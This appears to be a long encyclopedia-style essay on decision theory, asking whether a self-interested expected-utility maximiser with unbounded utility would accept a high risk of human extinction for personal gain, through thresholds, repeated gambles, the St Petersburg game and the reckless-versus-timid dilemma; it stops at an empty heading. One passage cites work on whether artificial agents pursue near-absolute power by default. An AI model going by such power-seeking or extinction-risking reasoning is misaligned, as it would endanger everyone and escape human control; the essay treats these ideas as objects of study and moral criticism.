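# Whether agents with unbounded personal utility would accept high risks of human extinction

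## What does it mean to accept a risk of extinction for personal gain?

A person accepts a risk of human extinction for personal gain when they choose an action that may kill everyone, themselves included, because of what they stand to gain if it goes well. The subject belongs mainly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, but it also borders on economics and ethics.

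Suppose one person has sole control of a project that, if carried out, will either give them the power to bring about almost anything they want or kill every human being. They can also leave the project alone and go on with an ordinary life. On one standard account of rational choice, if the prize is large enough, it is rational for a purely self-interested person to proceed even with a 99% chance of killing everyone, though most onlookers would think it mad.

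### Expected utility

That account is expected utility theory. To apply it, one lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a number (its utility), multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, EU(A) = Σ P(o)·U(o), where P(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent chooses option A. An agent here is a person, or anything else that makes choices in pursuit of goals. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

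The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Someone setting out on a walk thinks that rain is 60% likely. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the better choice is to leave it. A choice under risk therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

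Contemporary decision theorists usually take those gaps in utility to summarise an agent's preferences, including preferences among gambles. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick instead understood utility as an amount of pleasure. A person might expect unlimited power to be a thousand times as enjoyable as ordinary life and still refuse a 10% risk of death to get it. On the modern reading, that refusal shows that unlimited power has nowhere near a thousand times the utility of ordinary life for this person.

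The utility scale also has no natural zero. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. If extinction, ordinary life and success have utilities of 0, 1 and 35, then 100, 101 and 135 describe the same agent equally well. Calling success "35 times as good" as ordinary life is therefore meaningful only if extinction is set at zero.

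### What the agent stands to win and lose

Expected utility theory does not require selfishness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can prefer to die rather than let their child die, and can maximise expected utility while acting on that preference. The argument about extinction needs the extra assumption that the agent cares about personal utility, which depends only on how things go for the agent itself.

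The agent compares the project with its status quo, which is the whole life it expects if it declines, including the pleasures, the dangers and the eventual end. An agent that expects a long and comfortable life has more to lose than one that expects to die next year.

The personal gain is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, for instance by controlling a decisive technology. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power could choose the outcome it liked best, so no other position could give it higher expected utility. Absolute power is very unlikely to exist in practice, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because small reductions in what an agent can achieve make only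 small differences to its expected utility.

How much such a prize can be worth depends on the agent's utility function. A bounded function puts an upper limit on the value of any outcome, while under an unbounded one, for any outcome there is another possible outcome worth twice as much. Tarsney works with a finite list of outcomes, which guarantees an upper limit. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could have an unbounded utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, counts infinite or unbounded value among the four major challenges to the theory.

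### The acceptable-risk threshold

Let extinction have a utility of 0, the status quo a utility of u, and success a utility of U, with U greater than u and both above zero. If p is the probability of extinction, then success has probability 1 − p, and the project has an expected utility of (1 − p)U + p × 0. The agent goes ahead if this is more than it would get by staying put:

(1 − p)U > u, which is the same as p < 1 − u/U.

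The acceptable-risk threshold, 1 − u/U, is the probability of extinction below which the gamble has more expected utility than the status quo. It depends only on the utility ratio U/u. If success is worth twice as much as the status quo, the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. At a ratio of 35 it is 97.1%, and at a ratio of 1,000 it is 99.9%.

Even at small ratios, the agent would accept risks that most people would find alarming. If success is only 10% better than the status quo, the agent would accept a 9% chance of killing everyone. At large ratios, the threshold barely changes, rising by less than three percentage points as the ratio goes from 35 to 1,000. The minimum chance of success the agent requires is more informative there, because it falls from 1 in 35 to 1 in 1,000.

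An upper bound on an agent's utility limits the risk of extinction the agent would accept. If nothing could be worth more than three times the status quo, the agent would refuse any gamble with a risk of extinction above two in three. If utility is unbounded, then for any risk short of certainty, some possible prize would justify taking it. Near-omnipotence may not be such a prize, because a utility function can rise without limit and still place near-omnipotence only modestly above a good ordinary life.

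Health economists use the same arithmetic in a method called the standard gamble, with individual death in place of extinction. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) asked 302 members of the British public to imagine living for ten years with seizures from a brain tumour, and to compare this with a gamble between ten years of perfect health and a painless death within a week. If death has a utility of 0 and perfect health a utility of 1, the utility of living with seizures is the chance of perfect health at which a respondent finds the two options equally good. The mean utility was 0.337 for a life with at least one seizure a week that impairs awareness. On average, respondents would therefore accept about a 66% risk of death for perfect health, which corresponds to a utility ratio of about 3.

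There are reasons not to take that figure too literally. Even for a life with one milder seizure a year, the average acceptable risk was about 50%, which seems very high. Robinson and colleagues presented the gambles as a list of probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, which they acknowledge may lead people to choose values near the middle. More than half of the respondents found the task at least a little difficult, and all of their choices were hypothetical.

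The study also helps to show where the extinction argument is weakest. The health economists work out utilities from the risks that people say they would accept, whereas the extinction argument goes from an assumed utility ratio to a risk. But if utilities only summarise preferences among gambles, assuming a ratio of 1,000 already means assuming that the agent would take a 99.8% risk of death for the prize. The formula can only connect one preference to another, so it cannot establish that anyone has such preferences. For example, someone who would accept any risk of death up to 50% to become rich, and then any risk up to 50% to become near-omnipotent, has a utility ratio of 2 × 2 = 4 between near-omnipotence and the life they started with. If they are consistent, they must accept any risk up to 75% to get there in one step.

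### When the project can fail harmlessly

Real projects often come to nothing. Suppose that the project can also fail harmlessly, with probability q, and leave the agent with its status quo. If s is the probability of success, the agent now goes ahead when sU + qu > u. Since p, q and s add up to 1, this simplifies to

p/s < U/u − 1.

The probability of harmless failure cancels out, so the agent's choice depends on how likely extinction is relative to success. At a utility ratio of 2, the agent will accept the risk if extinction is no more likely than success. At 35, it will accept extinction being up to 34 times as likely as success, and at 1,000, up to 999 times. A higher probability of harmless failure reduces the maximum acceptable probability of extinction, because it leaves less probability for extinction and success combined, but it reduces the minimum acceptable probability of success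 by the same factor.

| Utility ratio | Highest risk of extinction, no harmless failure | Lowest chance of success, no harmless failure | Highest risk of extinction, 90% harmless failure | Lowest chance of success, 90% harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 35 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.99% | 0.01% |

A high chance of harmless failure makes a single attempt less dangerous to the world, but it offers much less protection if the agent can try again. For example, an agent with a ratio of 35 would accept a project with a 9% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of harmless failure. Extinction is nine times as likely as success, and nine is less than 34. After a harmless failure, the agent faces the same choice and accepts again. If it continues until it either succeeds or causes extinction, the chance of extinction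 is 90%.

### Extinction and one's own death

For a pure egoist, whose utility comes entirely from its own life while it lasts, extinction is exactly as bad as its own death. *The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), shows this with a simple model. In each period humanity goes extinct with probability M, and if it does not, each person dies individually with probability m. A person's chance of surviving the period is then (1 − M)(1 − m). Swapping the two risks leaves the product unchanged, so a selfish person who maximises expected lifetime utility has no reason to prefer a 10% risk of dying alone to a 10% risk of dying along with everyone else. The egoist's calculation can include any distress it feels at knowing what it is about to do, because that distress is part of its own life, but it gives no additional weight to the deaths of eight billion other people.

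The individual and extinction risks are no longer equivalent once the agent cares about its children. Growiec and Prettner also model a person who values the consumption of descendants as much as their own. If births exactly replace deaths, the individual risk m drops out of the calculation, because there is always a living family member to consume what the dead person would have. The extinction risk M remains in full, because extinction kills the whole family. In a version based on the "interests" of genes, where a child carries only about half of a parent's genome, children make up for part of the loss from an individual death but none of the loss from extinction.

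Suppose that a parent assigns a utility of 0 to extinction, 10 to the status quo, 40 to success, and 6 to a future in which the parent dies and the children live. This parent would accept up to an 88% risk of dying alone for a chance at success, but only up to a 75% risk of extinction. An egoist who assigns the same utilities to the status quo and success would assign 0 to both kinds of death and accept up to a 75% risk of either.

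Concern for reputation or legacy can work in a similar way, even in people nobody would call altruists. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would feel if we knew an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after our own peaceful deaths. In a passage quoted by Big Think, he suggests that even a tycoon devoted to his own glory might find his ambitions pointless if humanity were about to disappear. An agent that wants people to admire it after its death has a selfish reason to treat extinction as worse than its own death alone, so the two are strictly equivalent only for an agent that is indifferent to everything after its death.

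### Behaviour, existence and justification

Three questions about this kind of agent are easy to confuse: what it would do, whether any such agents exist, and whether its choice would be right.

The threshold formula shows only what the agent would do, given its utilities and its beliefs about the odds. Whether anyone resembles this agent is an empirical question. Expected utility theory is poor evidence by itself, because it is primarily a theory of how people should choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it predicts many real decisions incorrectly. Even a ruthless and ambitious person might refuse a gamble with a 97% chance of death.

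Whether the choice would be right is a moral question, and a high expected personal utility does little to settle it. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver who asks a passenger for permission to jump a bridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The passenger declines. Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. He is weighing a risk to everyone against a benefit to everyone, whereas the egoist counts only its own gain.

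Consent is harder to define than the taxi case suggests. Häggström concedes that giving every affected person a veto would block any large engineering project, and asks instead for democratic consent from a well-informed public. He also insists that explaining why people take such risks does not excuse them. An egoist that risked everyone's life for its own benefit might have consistent preferences, but the people it put at risk would still have good reason to object.

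## How does expected-utility reasoning lead to near-certain catastrophe?

An agent can put everyone at serious risk without wanting near-omnipotence. By the formula for the acceptable-risk threshold, someone who expects a project to make the rest of their life 1% better should accept up to a 0.99% chance that it kills everyone, because 1 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099. One argument based on this arithmetic, which first appeared online in 2009, is that a society of rational agents will probably exterminate itself, even if nobody in it wants extinction and each risk is tiny.

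### Small risks taken often

Suppose that once a century, some party to a conflict uses a technology with a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of ending all life. This figure comes from a reported estimate of the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. The decision-makers can easily justify the risk if losing the war would probably kill them, because an extra 3 in 1,000,000 chance of death hardly matters by comparison. Even in peacetime, a benefit worth 0.0003% of their remaining lifetime utility would justify it, which is about 80 minutes of life for someone with fifty good years left.

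If p is the risk per century, the chance that the catastrophe comes in century n is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The average waiting time is the sum of n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all n, which equals 1/p. With p at 3 in a million, that is 333,333 centuries, or 33.3 million years. The original calculation gave about 33.8 million years, which is slightly too high, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The chance of extinction within 23 million years is 50%.

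*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) makes the same point about a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin. If it was reasonable to take the risk once, it seems equally reasonable to take it again after surviving, and someone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined with probability 1. After ten thousand rounds, the chance of ruin is 63%.

The estimate of tens of millions of years assumes one dangerous decision per century, but faster technological change would bring such decisions closer together. Humanity would face 33.3 million years' worth of decisions in about 1,800 years if the pace of change doubles every hundred years, or in about 47 years if it doubles every two years.

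These projections are fragile because exponential growth in the pace of technology has to end at some point, and there may be only a limited number of technologies that can kill everyone. Extinction becomes certain only if the risks over all future time add up to infinity. If the risk began at 3 in a million and halved every century, the total would stay below 6 in a million, and humanity would almost certainly survive indefinitely. The advice in *The Precautionary Principle* to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable is therefore too strong for risks that shrink quickly or that people take only a few times.

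### Five ways out

There are five obvious ways in which humanity might escape, and the 2009 argument needs all of them to fail.

According to the argument, humanity may not be able to outpace disaster by spreading to other planets and star systems, because weapons may also gain reach, perhaps enough to destroy stars, and one disaster can set off another. For example, a disease could travel between planets, or an attack on one planet could provoke retaliation against another. The speed of light also limits expansion, so the volume a civilisation occupies can grow only with the cube of time, while the pace of technological change supposedly grows exponentially. This is the most speculative part of the case. No known physics offers a way to destroy a galaxy, and the distances between stars would protect scattered settlements from most things that could kill everyone on Earth.

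Technology might instead settle into a state where defence reliably beats attack. The reply is that defences would have to hold the risk below one in a million per century, and no known defensive technology fails so rarely. But how reliable the defences must be depends on how large the risk would be without them. If it would be 3 in a million per century, a defence that fails one time in three brings it down to one in a million. Defences would need a failure rate of one in a million only if every century brought an attack that would otherwise kill everyone, and that world is far more dangerous than the one the argument started with.

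People might also stop having conflicts, although many Europeans believed this was happening shortly before the First World War, and groups that avoid conflict may lose out to groups that don't. More importantly, even without conflict, people take small risks with everyone's future for the sake of prosperity or scientific knowledge. Reassuring calculations can reduce those risks only so far, because the calculations may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a trillion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the real risk is about one in a million.

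Rational agents with very long lives might protect the future for their own sake, because they would have more to lose. When a benefit lasts as long as the agent does, however, a longer life increases the gain as well as the loss, and the two effects cancel out. Long-lived agents would be more careful only about temporary benefits. A gain equivalent to one extra good year justifies a risk of about 2% for someone with fifty years left, but only about one in a million for someone with a million years left. Even this extra caution would disappear if they heavily discounted the distant future. According to the argument, they will discount it, because the future is uncertain and because people may care less about a future self who no longer resembles them.

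The remaining hope is that people's utility functions will come to include the welfare of others. One reply is that this makes no difference if everyone shares the benefit. If a new technology makes all eight billion lives 1% better, someone who cares equally about everyone alive would accept the same 0.99% risk of extinction as an egoist. If only the decision-maker gains, the same altruist would accept a risk of at most about one in 800 billion.

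Most people fall between these extremes and care deeply about a few others. Someone who values five lives equally, including their own, would accept up to a 0.2% risk of extinction to improve their own life by 1%. They would refuse a risk of 3 in a million only if they cared that much about more than 3,300 people. Ordinary affection for family and friends would therefore stop people from taking some large risks for their own benefit, but few of the tiny ones.

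The argument also assumes that selfish agents will outcompete unselfish ones. This assumption is weak because evolution favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, and caring for others is often one of them.

### The card game

The accumulation argument holds even if no one hopes for a huge prize. A card game from the debate that followed illustrates the case of a single agent that can keep improving its own prospects without limit.

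A player can draw cards from an endless shuffled deck. Half of the cards have a star, which doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life. One in ten has a skull, which kills only the player in the original version but kills everyone in this one. The other 40% do nothing. The two versions are equivalent to a pure egoist.

If the player's current utility is u and death has a utility of 0, one draw has an expected utility of

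0.5 × 2u + 0.4 × u + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4u.

Each card therefore multiplies expected utility by 1.4 and the chance of survival by 0.9. The table shows the results of deciding in advance to draw a fixed number of cards, where the status quo has a utility of 1.

| Cards drawn | Expected utility | Chance of survival | Average utility if the player survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 34.9% | 83 |
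| 50 | 20.2 million | 0.5% | 3.9 billion |

The agent never has a reason to stop, because drawing one more card before stopping always gives it 1.4 times its current utility in expectation. But if it follows this reasoning forever, it will draw a skull with probability 1. If it draws one card per second, there is a 99.8% chance that everyone will be dead within a minute.

Some philosophers accept that a rational person can take gambles they will almost certainly lose. *On expected utility, part 2* argues that winning is sometimes worth it, and that small probabilities are "just bigger conditional probabilities in disguise". A player who has survived 49 cards faces the same odds on the fiftieth as on the first. If they would draw again at that point, it is inconsistent to leave the fiftieth card out of the plan now. The essay's own examples are more appealing, such as a slim chance to save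 a thousand lives, or a career spent on preventing a 1% risk to humanity's existence. Failing at those mostly wastes a person's own time and effort, whereas losing the card game kills everyone. The same reasoning still applies to an egoist if the prizes really are as valuable to it as the game assumes.

### Finding a place to stop

With an endless deck, there is no best plan. Drawing 51 cards beats drawing 50, and 52 beats 51, but drawing forever is worse than never starting. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) uses the term "discontinuity at infinity" for cases like this, where the choices in an infinite sequence each look reasonable but lead towards one that is far worse.

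Its main example is Satan's apple, a puzzle from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Eating any one piece is a small gain whatever she does about the others, so she seems to have a reason to eat each piece.

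Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory against such cases by arguing that a rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves to a plan. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) points out that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests that we should reject it.

If the card player can commit to drawing a set number of cards, they can avoid drawing forever. But each larger number still looks better, so they have no reason to commit to a small one.

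The essay *Puzzles for Some* suggests another approach, which is to leave each bet to a random process, such as drawing a ball from an urn, and to stop at the first ball of the wrong colour. Suppose that before each card in the card game, including the first, the player continues with probability r and otherwise stops for good. The expected utility is (1 − r)/(1 − 1.4r) if r is below 5/7, and the chance of survival is (1 − r)/(1 − 0.9r). If r is 0.7, the player has an expected utility of 15 and an 81% chance of survival. Committing to eight cards gives almost the same expected utility but only a 43% chance of survival.

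When r reaches 5/7, the expected utility becomes infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a bet with infinite expected value. The player still has an 80% chance of survival. Since no plan can have more than infinite expected utility, expected-utility reasoning no longer gives the player a reason to prefer a deadlier one. But the player still has to follow the result of each draw from the urn. Once they draw an instruction to stop, they hold a finite utility again, and another card would multiply it by 1.4.

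Random stopping does not avoid this problem if the deck is finite. With fifty cards, drawing them all has the highest expected utility, despite a 99.5% risk of extinction. An endless deck raises a separate puzzle about infinity, but an expected-utility maximiser will accept near-certain extinction even in a finite game if the prizes are large enough.

### One large gamble or many small ones

For a single consistent agent, a series of gambles is equivalent to one large gamble with the same overall odds and prizes. Fifty cards amount to a bet with a 0.5% chance of survival and an average prize of 3.9 billion times the status quo.

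The individual steps can be much smaller. Suppose that an agent can repeatedly take a 0.9% risk of extinction to make its life 1% better. Each step slightly raises its expected utility. After a hundred steps, a surviving agent would be 2.7 times as well off, but it would have only a 40% chance of surviving that long. After a thousand, it would be about 21,000 times as well off, with a 0.012% chance of having survived. The agent would accept all thousand steps at the outset, because their expected utility is about 2.5 times that of the status quo. *Lifespan Dilemma* describes a similar chain, in which an agent gives up a probable long life for a tiny chance of an unimaginably longer one.

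People who would refuse the large gamble may still accept the small steps that make it up, because each step looks harmless on its own. If they would still refuse the whole gamble on reflection, they should also refuse some of the steps, or at least check where the steps lead before taking the next one. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, defended continuing to play a double-or-nothing game with the Earth as the stake, even after an interviewer pointed out that it would probably end with the Earth lost.

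In the version with one dangerous decision per century, by contrast, the risk is spread over generations and nobody accepts a high overall risk. Each decision-maker takes a 3-in-a-million gamble for their own benefit and leaves later decisions to other people. An upper limit on personal utility could stop the card player, but it would not prevent this accumulation, because even a very small gain makes each gamble worth taking. Someone would have to add up the risks and have the power to refuse some of them. A single benevolent world authority might do that, but setting one up would be hard to undo and could itself be a dangerous gamble.

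### Objections to the card game

Utility already takes diminishing returns into account. If a second house brings less satisfaction than the first, it adds less utility, and a star doubles the total after that adjustment. This answers the common reaction to the game that nobody could enjoy life a billion times more than they do now.

This reply preserves the mathematics but makes the game less informative. Under the modern definition of utility, doubling your utility means giving you something for which you would accept a 50% risk of death. A player offered such a prize will naturally take a gamble in which success is five times as likely as death. Anyone who can't think of a prize worth a 50% risk of death has good reason to doubt that their utility could be doubled even once.

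If the stars double pleasure instead, a rational player may well refuse. A card is worth drawing only if doubling the player's pleasure raises their utility by more than 20%, since success is five times as likely as death. Suppose pleasure, h, starts at 1 and utility is h/(1 + h), which can never exceed 1. The first star would raise utility from 0.5 to 0.67, an increase of a third, so the player draws. The second would raise it to 0.8, an increase of exactly 20%, which leaves the player indifferent. The third would add only 11%, so the player refuses, having accepted a total risk of death of at most 31%.

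One might also try to avoid ruin by staking only part of what one has, as gamblers do with the Kelly criterion, a formula for the fraction of one's wealth to stake on a repeated bet. For a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, the fraction is 20%. Someone who stakes everything each time increases their expected wealth by 20% per round, but has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. The Kelly bettor's wealth typically grows by about 2% per round and never falls to zero. As *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) explains, over enough rounds the Kelly bettor will, with probability 1, end up richer than anyone using a different strategy.

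The Kelly criterion is no alternative to expected utility theory, though, because it maximises the expected value of a particular utility function, the logarithm of wealth. It also requires stakes that can be divided, like savings, and humanity's existence can't be divided that way. The more useful version of the objection is that dangerous projects often have safer variants. Suppose success is worth 35 times the status quo, and a year of testing would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 10%. Testing raises the project's expected utility from 17.5 to 31.5, ignoring any loss from the delay. Even a ruthless egoist would normally wait, unless a rival might finish first or the opportunity might disappear. This is compatible with the 2009 argument even if it is true of almost every decision, because the argument requires an unavoidable all-or-nothing choice only about once a century.

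*Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses a 1998 experiment in which Chanel and Chichilnisky offered people $220,000 to swallow one of a billion pills, only one of which was deadly. About half refused. If those who refused valued each extra dollar equally, they must have valued their lives at more than $220 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. Someone who gave death a utility of minus infinity would refuse every gamble with their life, yet people routinely run larger risks to cross a road. Refusing the pill is therefore better evidence that people handle tiny probabilities inconsistently than that they could never accept a risk of death.

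The objection that most limits the game is that utility may have a ceiling. If no outcome could be worth more than 1,000 times the player's status quo, their utility can double at most nine times, to 512, after which another full doubling is impossible. The player's chance of surviving to the ninth star is (5/6)⁹, or about 19%. They might still accept other gambles for the remaining improvement, but a player who gambles only when it raises expected utility would never accept an overall risk above 99.9%. Extinction is then no longer certain, but an agent with a ceiling that high could still be very dangerous.

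## Can a rational agent have unbounded utility, and does the argument need it?

The argument about extinction doesn't depend on whether a rational agent's utility must have a ceiling, although a ceiling would eventually stop the card player. The usual argument for a ceiling comes from the St. Petersburg game, a coin game that mathematicians have discussed for three centuries, and it is weaker than it first appears.

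### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, and it takes its name from the journal in which his cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and in general $2ⁿ on flip n. The chance of getting that far and then stopping is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected value:

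½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price for a ticket, even though they have a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less.

The puzzle is fairly easy to solve when the prizes are money. No bank can pay unlimited prizes, and if the payments stop growing at 2⁴⁰ dollars (about $1.1 trillion), the ticket is worth only $41. Money also matters less to people the more they have. The mathematician Cramér suggested in 1728 that its value might rise with its square root. On that assumption, a version of the game with prizes half as large is worth about 2.9 coins. But if the bank offers 4ⁿ coins, whose square root is 2ⁿ, the expected utility is infinite again. As long as utility has no ceiling, we can always describe prizes worth 2ⁿ units of utility. They could be days in heaven, or hours attached to a machine that produces any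 experience the player wants.

For an egoist with unbounded utility, a prize of this kind would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. Suppose a project has one chance in a trillion of letting the agent play for such prizes, and otherwise kills everyone. A trillionth of an infinite expected utility is still infinite, so the project has a higher expected utility than any ordinary life. The agent only has to give the offer some chance of being genuine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Hájek and Smithson, so it doesn't help much to reply that nobody could really offer the game.

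### What the axioms rule out

This behaviour conflicts with an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. If option A is worse than B and B is worse than C, continuity requires some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is extinction, B is ordinary life, and C is the St Petersburg game played for utility. Any positive chance of C makes the gamble better than ordinary life, while a zero chance leaves only extinction, which is worse. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as ordinary life, so the agent violates continuity.

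The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a set of axioms about preferences, and he and Peter Fishburn discovered only later that these axioms imply bounded utility. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) attributes this result mainly to completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank every option against every other. The rest of Savage's axioms are compatible with unbounded utility if the agent may leave some gambles with infinite expected utility unranked.

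The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the best-known axioms, those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, among the systems that imply an upper bound on utility. They do so only if they apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, someone who values every extra dollar equally satisfies them all and has no upper bound. The theorems therefore show that unbounded utility is hard to combine with a complete ranking of infinite gambles. Someone who will only ever face finite gambles might reasonably be unconcerned by this.

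*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives a more troubling argument. Its character Lin values every dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and to add $100. The tickets are equally good and the ride costs $50, so Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's coin has already landed and that the other ticket paid $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses to exchange it for $116 and goes home. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid, so she was certain to end up with her original ticket and $50 less.

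Russell and Isaacs think that rational preferences must exclude this kind of sure loss. They show that this also rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. A deck that doubles the player's utility forever creates such a sequence, so the endless card game requires preferences that they consider irrational.

Surprisingly, the best argument against unbounded utility doesn't exclude every agent that values one outcome infinitely more than another. An egoist could rank gambles first by their chance of near-omnipotence, and consider the chance of ordinary life only to break ties. Near-omnipotence would then be infinitely better than ordinary life, but there would be no endless series of better and better prizes. The egoist violates continuity, which Russell and Isaacs regard as little more than a mathematical convenience.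 It would accept any risk of extinction below 100%. Such an agent is hard to imagine, since it would give up a happy life for one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of near-omnipotence.

### The devil at the deathbed

The same conflict arises with finite gambles. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 693 trades, the probability has fallen to one half. After 50,000, it is below one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

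Every trade looks like an excellent bargain, yet the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of valuing gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if, for any good outcome and any positive probability, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of it that small is better than having the good outcome for sure.
- It is timid if there is some payoff, and some slight fall in the probability of getting it, that no increase in the size of the payoff could make up for. This has to hold however strictly one interprets "slight".
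- It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a view isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always compensate for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of these falls leads from certainty to any probability, however small. If the view is also transitive, the final gamble must be better than the original certainty, which makes the view reckless. Under expected utility theory, an agent is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

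A bounded agent stops accepting the devil's trades at a definite point. Suppose an agent assigns y more years of life a utility of y/(y + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent accepts the first five trades and has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth, which would give a million years, because it would raise their utility by less than 0.1% even if it succeeded. Refusing 900,000 extra years to avoid a 0.1% risk looks odd. But someone who accepted every trade would be dead, while this agent has accepted a total risk of death of only 0.5%.

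### The costs of timidity

One problem with timidity appears when the payoff is already unlikely. In another case from Beckstead and Thomas, a raffle gives a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose an engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. The change seems clearly worthwhile. The engineer can repeat it, each time multiplying the usual number by ten and subtracting one from the number saved if the fault occurs. After a thousand changes, the machine usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when activated, but saves nobody if the fault occurs. If each change is an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, but a sufficiently timid view implies that the original is at least as good.

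Another example uses a coin toss. Option A gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of ten billion happy years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and A is better. This applies directly to an egoist, and it is probably the hardest consequence of bounded personal utility to accept.

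Timidity also makes the value of a choice depend on things the choice can't affect. If the total value of the world has a ceiling, and great things happened in distant galaxies long ago, then saving millions of people from poverty today might have almost no value. An egoist doesn't care about other galaxies, so this objection is weaker against a limit on personal utility, but it still applies to the agent's own past. An agent that had lost its memory might have to find out whether it had already lived for a million years before it could decide whether another century was worth a 1% risk of death.

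### The costs of recklessness

Reckless agents have their own problems with infinity. Beckstead and Thomas show that they can face a gamble, such as the St Petersburg game, that is better than each of its possible outcomes. Reckless agents must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any certain finite reward. If our descendants were reckless in this way, they might use nearly all their resources to look for infinite value, even if they were almost certain it was impossible, and never build the utopia they could have had.

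For an egoist, the obvious infinite reward is living forever. Even a reckless egoist won't necessarily accept a near-certain catastrophe for a chance at immortality, because ordinary life may also offer a chance, which it would lose by dying early. Under a slightly stronger assumption, reckless agents try to make the probability of the infinite reward as high as possible and ignore everything else. Suppose that an egoist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of living long enough for someone else to discover how to make it immortal. If the project's success would guarantee immortality, the egoist accepts a risk of extinction up to 99.9%. If success would bring only a 1% chance of immortality, it refuses any risk above 90%.

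An agent that finds recklessness unconvincing may still be committed to it. Suppose the agent thinks its utility is probably bounded but gives some credence to a theory on which it is unbounded, and uses expected utility theory to handle this uncertainty too. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under fairly mild conditions, the agent's overall utility function is a weighted sum of the utility functions from each theory. If any of these is unbounded, so is the sum, and the agent is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas mention that the agent could avoid this by following the theory it finds most credible. They treat the result as a difficulty for using expected utility theory to handle such doubts, as much as a reason to be reckless.

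### Going round in a circle

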